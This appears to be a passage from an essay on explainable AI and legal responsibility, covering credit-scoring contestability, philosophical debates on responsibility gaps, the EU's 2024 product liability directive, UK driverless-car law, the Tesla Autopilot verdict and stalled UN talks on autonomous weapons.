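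### What else people need

The European right to explanation has already improved the legal position of people like CK. Credit agencies can no longer argue that only the lender decides, and neither secrecy nor complexity fully excuses them from explaining. But the CJEU did not spell out what the agency owed her until more than five years after the federal court's final ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answer. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

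Letting people test the model themselves could provide some of the missing help. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes that affected people should be able to try several changes of their choosing and see whether the decision would have been different. The company could then no longer show them only the result that suits it. The number of tries must be limited, because someone with unlimited access could copy the model or infer private information about other people from its outputs. Educated and well-off applicants might also learn to present themselves in ways that score well, while others fell further behind.

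Most people would not know which changes to try, so the paper supports Vredenburgh's idea of free caseworkers. Suppose Ana and a caseworker have ten tries. They might start by changing only her address. If her predicted risk falls from 31% to 24%, she would have got the loan had she lived in another part of town, and the caseworker can ask the bank whether it may use addresses this way. If the risk barely changes, they can try removing a repaid debt that still appears in her file.

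Someone independent must also be able to check that the answers come from the model the bank actually uses, since CK seems to have been given an explanation of the wrong calculation. The bank also needs an employee who can approve the loan after hearing Ana's objection. If that employee finds that the debt was repaid, she should also find out how many other customers have the same error in their files, because most of them will never ask.

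## Does holding someone liable require an explanation?

Suppose the bank finds the repaid debt in Ana's file and approves her loan, but by then someone else has bought the flat she wanted. She may want compensation from the bank and may also feel that someone there deserves blame. To blame someone fairly, you need to know something about what that person did and why, but a court can often order a company to pay without finding that anyone did wrong.

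### Harm with nobody to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a learning machine can do harm when nobody had the control and knowledge that blame requires. If an ordinary lift gets stuck, the manufacturer may be at fault for building it badly, or the owner for skipping maintenance. But a machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, so neither the manufacturer nor the owner can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. He called the resulting lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap, and he did not think society would realistically give up such machines to avoid it.

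Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they built it to make choices they could not foresee. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. His argument would still apply if the aircraft made fewer mistakes than human pilots.

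In 2019 Johannes Himmelreich replied that this argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether such weapons do harm. An officer who could have left the aircraft in its hangar seems to control whether it bombs anyone that day, even if she cannot predict its targets. Whether we can blame her also depends on what she knew. If tests had shown that the aircraft attacks one surrendering group in fifty, she knowingly took that risk and we can blame her for it. If it had recognised every surrender in thousands of realistic tests, blaming her would be much harder to justify.

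Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any gap in responsibility. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, that people can extend to new kinds of machine. After the bombing, for example, the army could demand an account from the officer and ground the aircraft. These responses would be sensible, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks the dead soldiers' families are entitled to blame a person.

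Peter Königs (2022) asks why a responsibility gap would matter even if it existed. He considers two worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the ethics of war, and finds neither convincing. Many harms already happen without anyone being at fault. If a freak gust swings the load of a well-maintained crane into a passer-by, we can compensate her without blaming anyone. And if driverless cars greatly reduced road deaths, it would be odd to reject them because the remaining victims had nobody to blame.

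### Herbert, April and the hiring program

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that we should try to close the responsibility gap. In their example, a company's hiring program ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and sex. If nobody is responsible, April is in the same moral position as Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Baum and colleagues find this hard to accept because many people helped set up the program, while nobody caused the disaster. They also argue that people decide more carefully when they may be blamed.

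The people who built or bought the program may have done nothing wrong, although they are the obvious ones to blame for an unfair decision. Even the least biased program anyone can make could treat people with a few unusual combinations of characteristics unfairly. Overall statistics may not reveal this, and developers often lack the data on protected characteristics needed to test for it. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person, the personnel manager Herbert, to make each decision after seeing the program's recommendation.

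Herbert's involvement alone does not make him blameworthy. Suppose he rejects April on the program's instruction and has good reason to trust it. He knows he is rejecting her, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. If the program's output also showed that it had relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might notice that the university is a historically Black one and become suspicious. He could then check how the program rated similar candidates, and he would deserve blame if he ignored the warning.

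Baum and colleagues add a second argument. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates because of her experience, grades, languages and work abroad, but the program leaves her out of its own top three. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. When the program's choices match his own, he does not need it. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is either pointless or undermines the responsibility Herbert is supposed to bear.

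This seems too strong. A disagreement can prompt Herbert to interview April again or ask a colleague to read her application, even if he never learns the program's reasons. Baum and colleagues also concede that a track record sometimes helps. If the program had been right in 70% of past disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary. But it is often hard to say who was right about a candidate nobody hired, and Herbert could not learn from a track record whether he was discriminating against April.

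The argument about knowledge is more convincing, but it requires a faithful explanation. If a language model wrote Herbert a fluent note about April's lack of management experience and left out her university, he would have even more reason to think the rejection was fair. He would still not be to blame, and April would be no better off.

A faithful explanation also exposes Herbert to blame, which gives him a reason not to read it. The loan officers in Chan's experiments had a similar motive when they avoided explanations that might have cost them their bonus. But avoiding an explanation on purpose is itself blameworthy, so Herbert has less of an excuse if the company shows him the explanation by default.

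Baum and colleagues do not require a human to make every decision. A driverless car may have no time to consult anyone, and they think a responsibility gap may be acceptable if such cars are clearly safer than human drivers. They do not make this exception for lethal weapons.

### Who answers to the affected person

Even if Herbert is not to blame, April can still ask him why he rejected her. For Coeckelbergh, the point of making a system explainable is to help people answer such questions. A person, not the machine, has to give the explanation, and the system must be transparent enough to make that possible.

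This makes the task easier in one way, because people who explain their actions never list every cause. They select what the listener wants and needs to know, and Coeckelbergh thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI. He suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need.

Explaining a failure can be hard because the answer may lie with people who left the project years ago. Others may use software for a purpose its developers didn't intend, and a component that has nothing to do with AI can also cause a failure. Coeckelbergh mentions the suggestion that a faulty sensor contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX. Without records of who did what and when, an airline cannot tell the victims' families much. Some systems, such as high-frequency trading and missile defence, act before anyone can ask why, and Coeckelbergh thinks society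 should consider whether to allow that much automation.

Someone can therefore be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. Herbert can look into April's complaint, tell her what he finds and reconsider her application, even if he could not have known about the bias. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help, but they think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and demand sanctions. If everyone involved took reasonable care, I am not sure whom she could fairly resent. I find it more plausible that April deserves an admission from the company that it treated her unjustly, which it can give only once it knows what happened.

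### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a driverless delivery van turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. The law has several ways of making someone pay for harm, and what the cyclist must prove besides her injury depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of liability | What the cyclist must prove |
|---|---|
| negligence | someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the crash |
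| vicarious liability | an employee committed a wrong, such as careless driving, in the course of the job |
| strict liability for a product | the van was defective, and the defect caused the crash |
| strict liability for running a vehicle | the van caused the crash |

Negligence is the hardest for her because she has to find a human failing, for example that the company never tested its vans at dusk. She needs to know a good deal about how the company operates, though not how the network works. Courts sometimes help by inferring carelessness from the accident itself. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court did not require him to show how it happened, because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. Judges may be less willing to draw this inference about a new technology whose ordinary failures they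 do not know.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. This works for a van with a human driver, and it would work for Herbert's company if Herbert discriminated. No employee drives a driverless van, so a court would have to treat the program as if it were an employee and ask whether it drove carelessly.

Strict liability, which applies even when nobody was careless, also changes a company's incentives. Suppose better cameras for the vans would cost €2 million and prevent ten injuries costing €300,000 each. A company that must pay for all ten saves €1 million by fitting the cameras, even if no court knows they exist. Under negligence, the company pays only the cyclists who can show that a reasonable company would have fitted the cameras. If four of the ten can show this, the company owes €1.2 million and saves money by keeping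 the old cameras.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the preamble, in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and this includes AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

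A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale because of software under its control, including machine-learning algorithms. Under these rules, the manufacturer may have to pay for what a machine learned after its sale, even though Matthias thought that nobody could fairly take the blame for it.

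The cyclist must in principle prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The rules make this easier in several steps:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the van's records of the crash. Where proportionate, the company must present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets.
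2. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the van was defective. It does the same if the van broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the crash.
3. If the van was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If she still faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

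The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The preamble lists machine learning as an example of technical complexity. The cyclist does not have to explain how the van's AI works, or even how its features make her case harder to prove. She might show that a defect is likely with a video of the van turning into her lane and reports of similar crashes by the same model of van. The company would then have to show that the van was safe enough, which will be difficult if its own engineers do not know why the van turned. Opacity therefore mainly hurts the company that chose the opaque system, which gives it a reason to keep good records and perhaps to use an AI model that is easier to understand.

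One of the company's defences also depends on what someone could have known. The company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the van was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what this company knew. If the van often misses cyclists at dusk, ordinary tests would have revealed the defect even though nobody can interpret the network. The defence might succeed if the van fails only with a very rare combination of lighting, clothing and reflections.

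The rules do not help Ana or April, because they cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not count by themselves. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems and link a company's fault to an AI's output. The Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of what the directive would cover. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. April can still use anti-discrimination law, under which an employer in the EU must disprove discrimination once an applicant shows facts that suggest it.

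Each EU country also had to write the product liability rules into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the late summer, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament.

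Delay matters because people generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late in adopting the directive, an injured cyclist there would have to ask the court to interpret the old law in line with the new rules, or try to claim compensation from the state. National laws will also differ slightly. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden may make it easier to show excessive difficulties.

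### Driverless cars in Britain and a verdict against Tesla

Britain separates compensation from blame more sharply. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays when a car that is driving itself causes an accident, and can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian does not have to explain anything about the software to be compensated, and the insurer and manufacturer can dispute the cause afterwards.

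Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving while an authorised car is driving itself, though she must respond to a valid request from the car to take over. A company takes responsibility for how the car drives, and commits a crime if it hides or misstates important safety information. Before authorising cars, the government must publish safety principles intended to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average drivers in Waymo's comparison. This arrangement is close to Pereira's idea of a licensing authority that is accountable for its tests. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of accidents without assigning blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

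In August 2025 a US jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the human driver was clearly at fault. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury set compensation at $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

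The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The jurors could judge the company's choices about design and warnings without knowing why the software failed to stop the car, but they needed a record of the crash. Tesla had said it could not find some of the data, and an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

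Punitive damages are meant to punish rather than compensate, so they depend on how badly people at Tesla behaved. They also make up most of the award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features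 that are not standard in the industry.

Autonomous weapons have no comparable set of rules. A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on them. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported such negotiations or were open to them, but all 128 members had to agree, and the United States and Russia were opposed. Government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working on "an instrument", as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that keep the use of force under meaningful human control. Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are enough.

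### When an explanation moves the blame

Baum and colleagues expect explanations to help us hold the right people responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations could have the opposite effect. We often blame people for acting on bad reasons, so a program that gives reasons may look like something we can blame, which draws attention away from the company that built it. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

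An explanation can also shift blame to the affected person. If the bank tells Ana that she would have got the loan with €3,000 more income, the refusal may look like the result of her own choices, although the bank set the cut-off and chose the data. Lima and colleagues think companies could exploit this impression that applicants control the outcome.

The experiments cited for this argument mostly did not test whether adding an explanation changes whom people blame, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But companies do have a motive to give explanations that shift blame to the victim. Under the EU's product liability rules, a company cannot reduce what it owes the cyclist by pointing to a third party's contribution, but it may owe her less if she was partly at fault. A statement that the van would have stopped if she had worn a reflective jacket could be true and save the company money,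 but it would be just as true that the van would have stopped with better cameras. The court should therefore ask for both statements, or let her own expert test the system.

Lima and colleagues recommend readable models over post-hoc explanations because such models make the designers' choices easier to see. They also call for binding regulation so that companies cannot use explanations to avoid responsibility.

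### What compensation leaves out

A cyclist who receives €300,000 from an insurer has money for her treatment and lost wages, even if nobody finds out why the van turned. Companies that have to pay such sums also have a reason to make their vans safer, but the strength of that incentive depends on the size of the sums. If finding and fixing the fault would cost €5 million and the expected claims come to €3 million, the company saves money by leaving the fault in place and paying for the injuries. A regulator can order it to fix the vans, but someone still has to find the fault.

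The cyclist may also want an apology. The company can say it is sorry she got hurt, but it cannot sincerely admit a mistake if it does not know whether it made one. Compensation can also arrive years before a proper account of what happened. Robodebt victims reached their first settlement in 2020, but the Royal Commission did not publish its final report until 2023.

Liability without an explanation works best for harms like a broken leg, which is an injury whatever caused it. But most refusals of a loan or job are lawful, and a refusal is a legal wrong only because of the reasons or the rule behind it. Group statistics can sometimes replace an explanation. If April shows that the program rejects Black women far more often than other applicants, the company has to defend its method, and it may owe her compensation even if nobody can explain her own ranking. Ana can't rely on such statistics,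 because they wouldn't reveal a repaid debt in one customer's file. She can claim for the flat she lost only if someone tells her that the debt counted against her.
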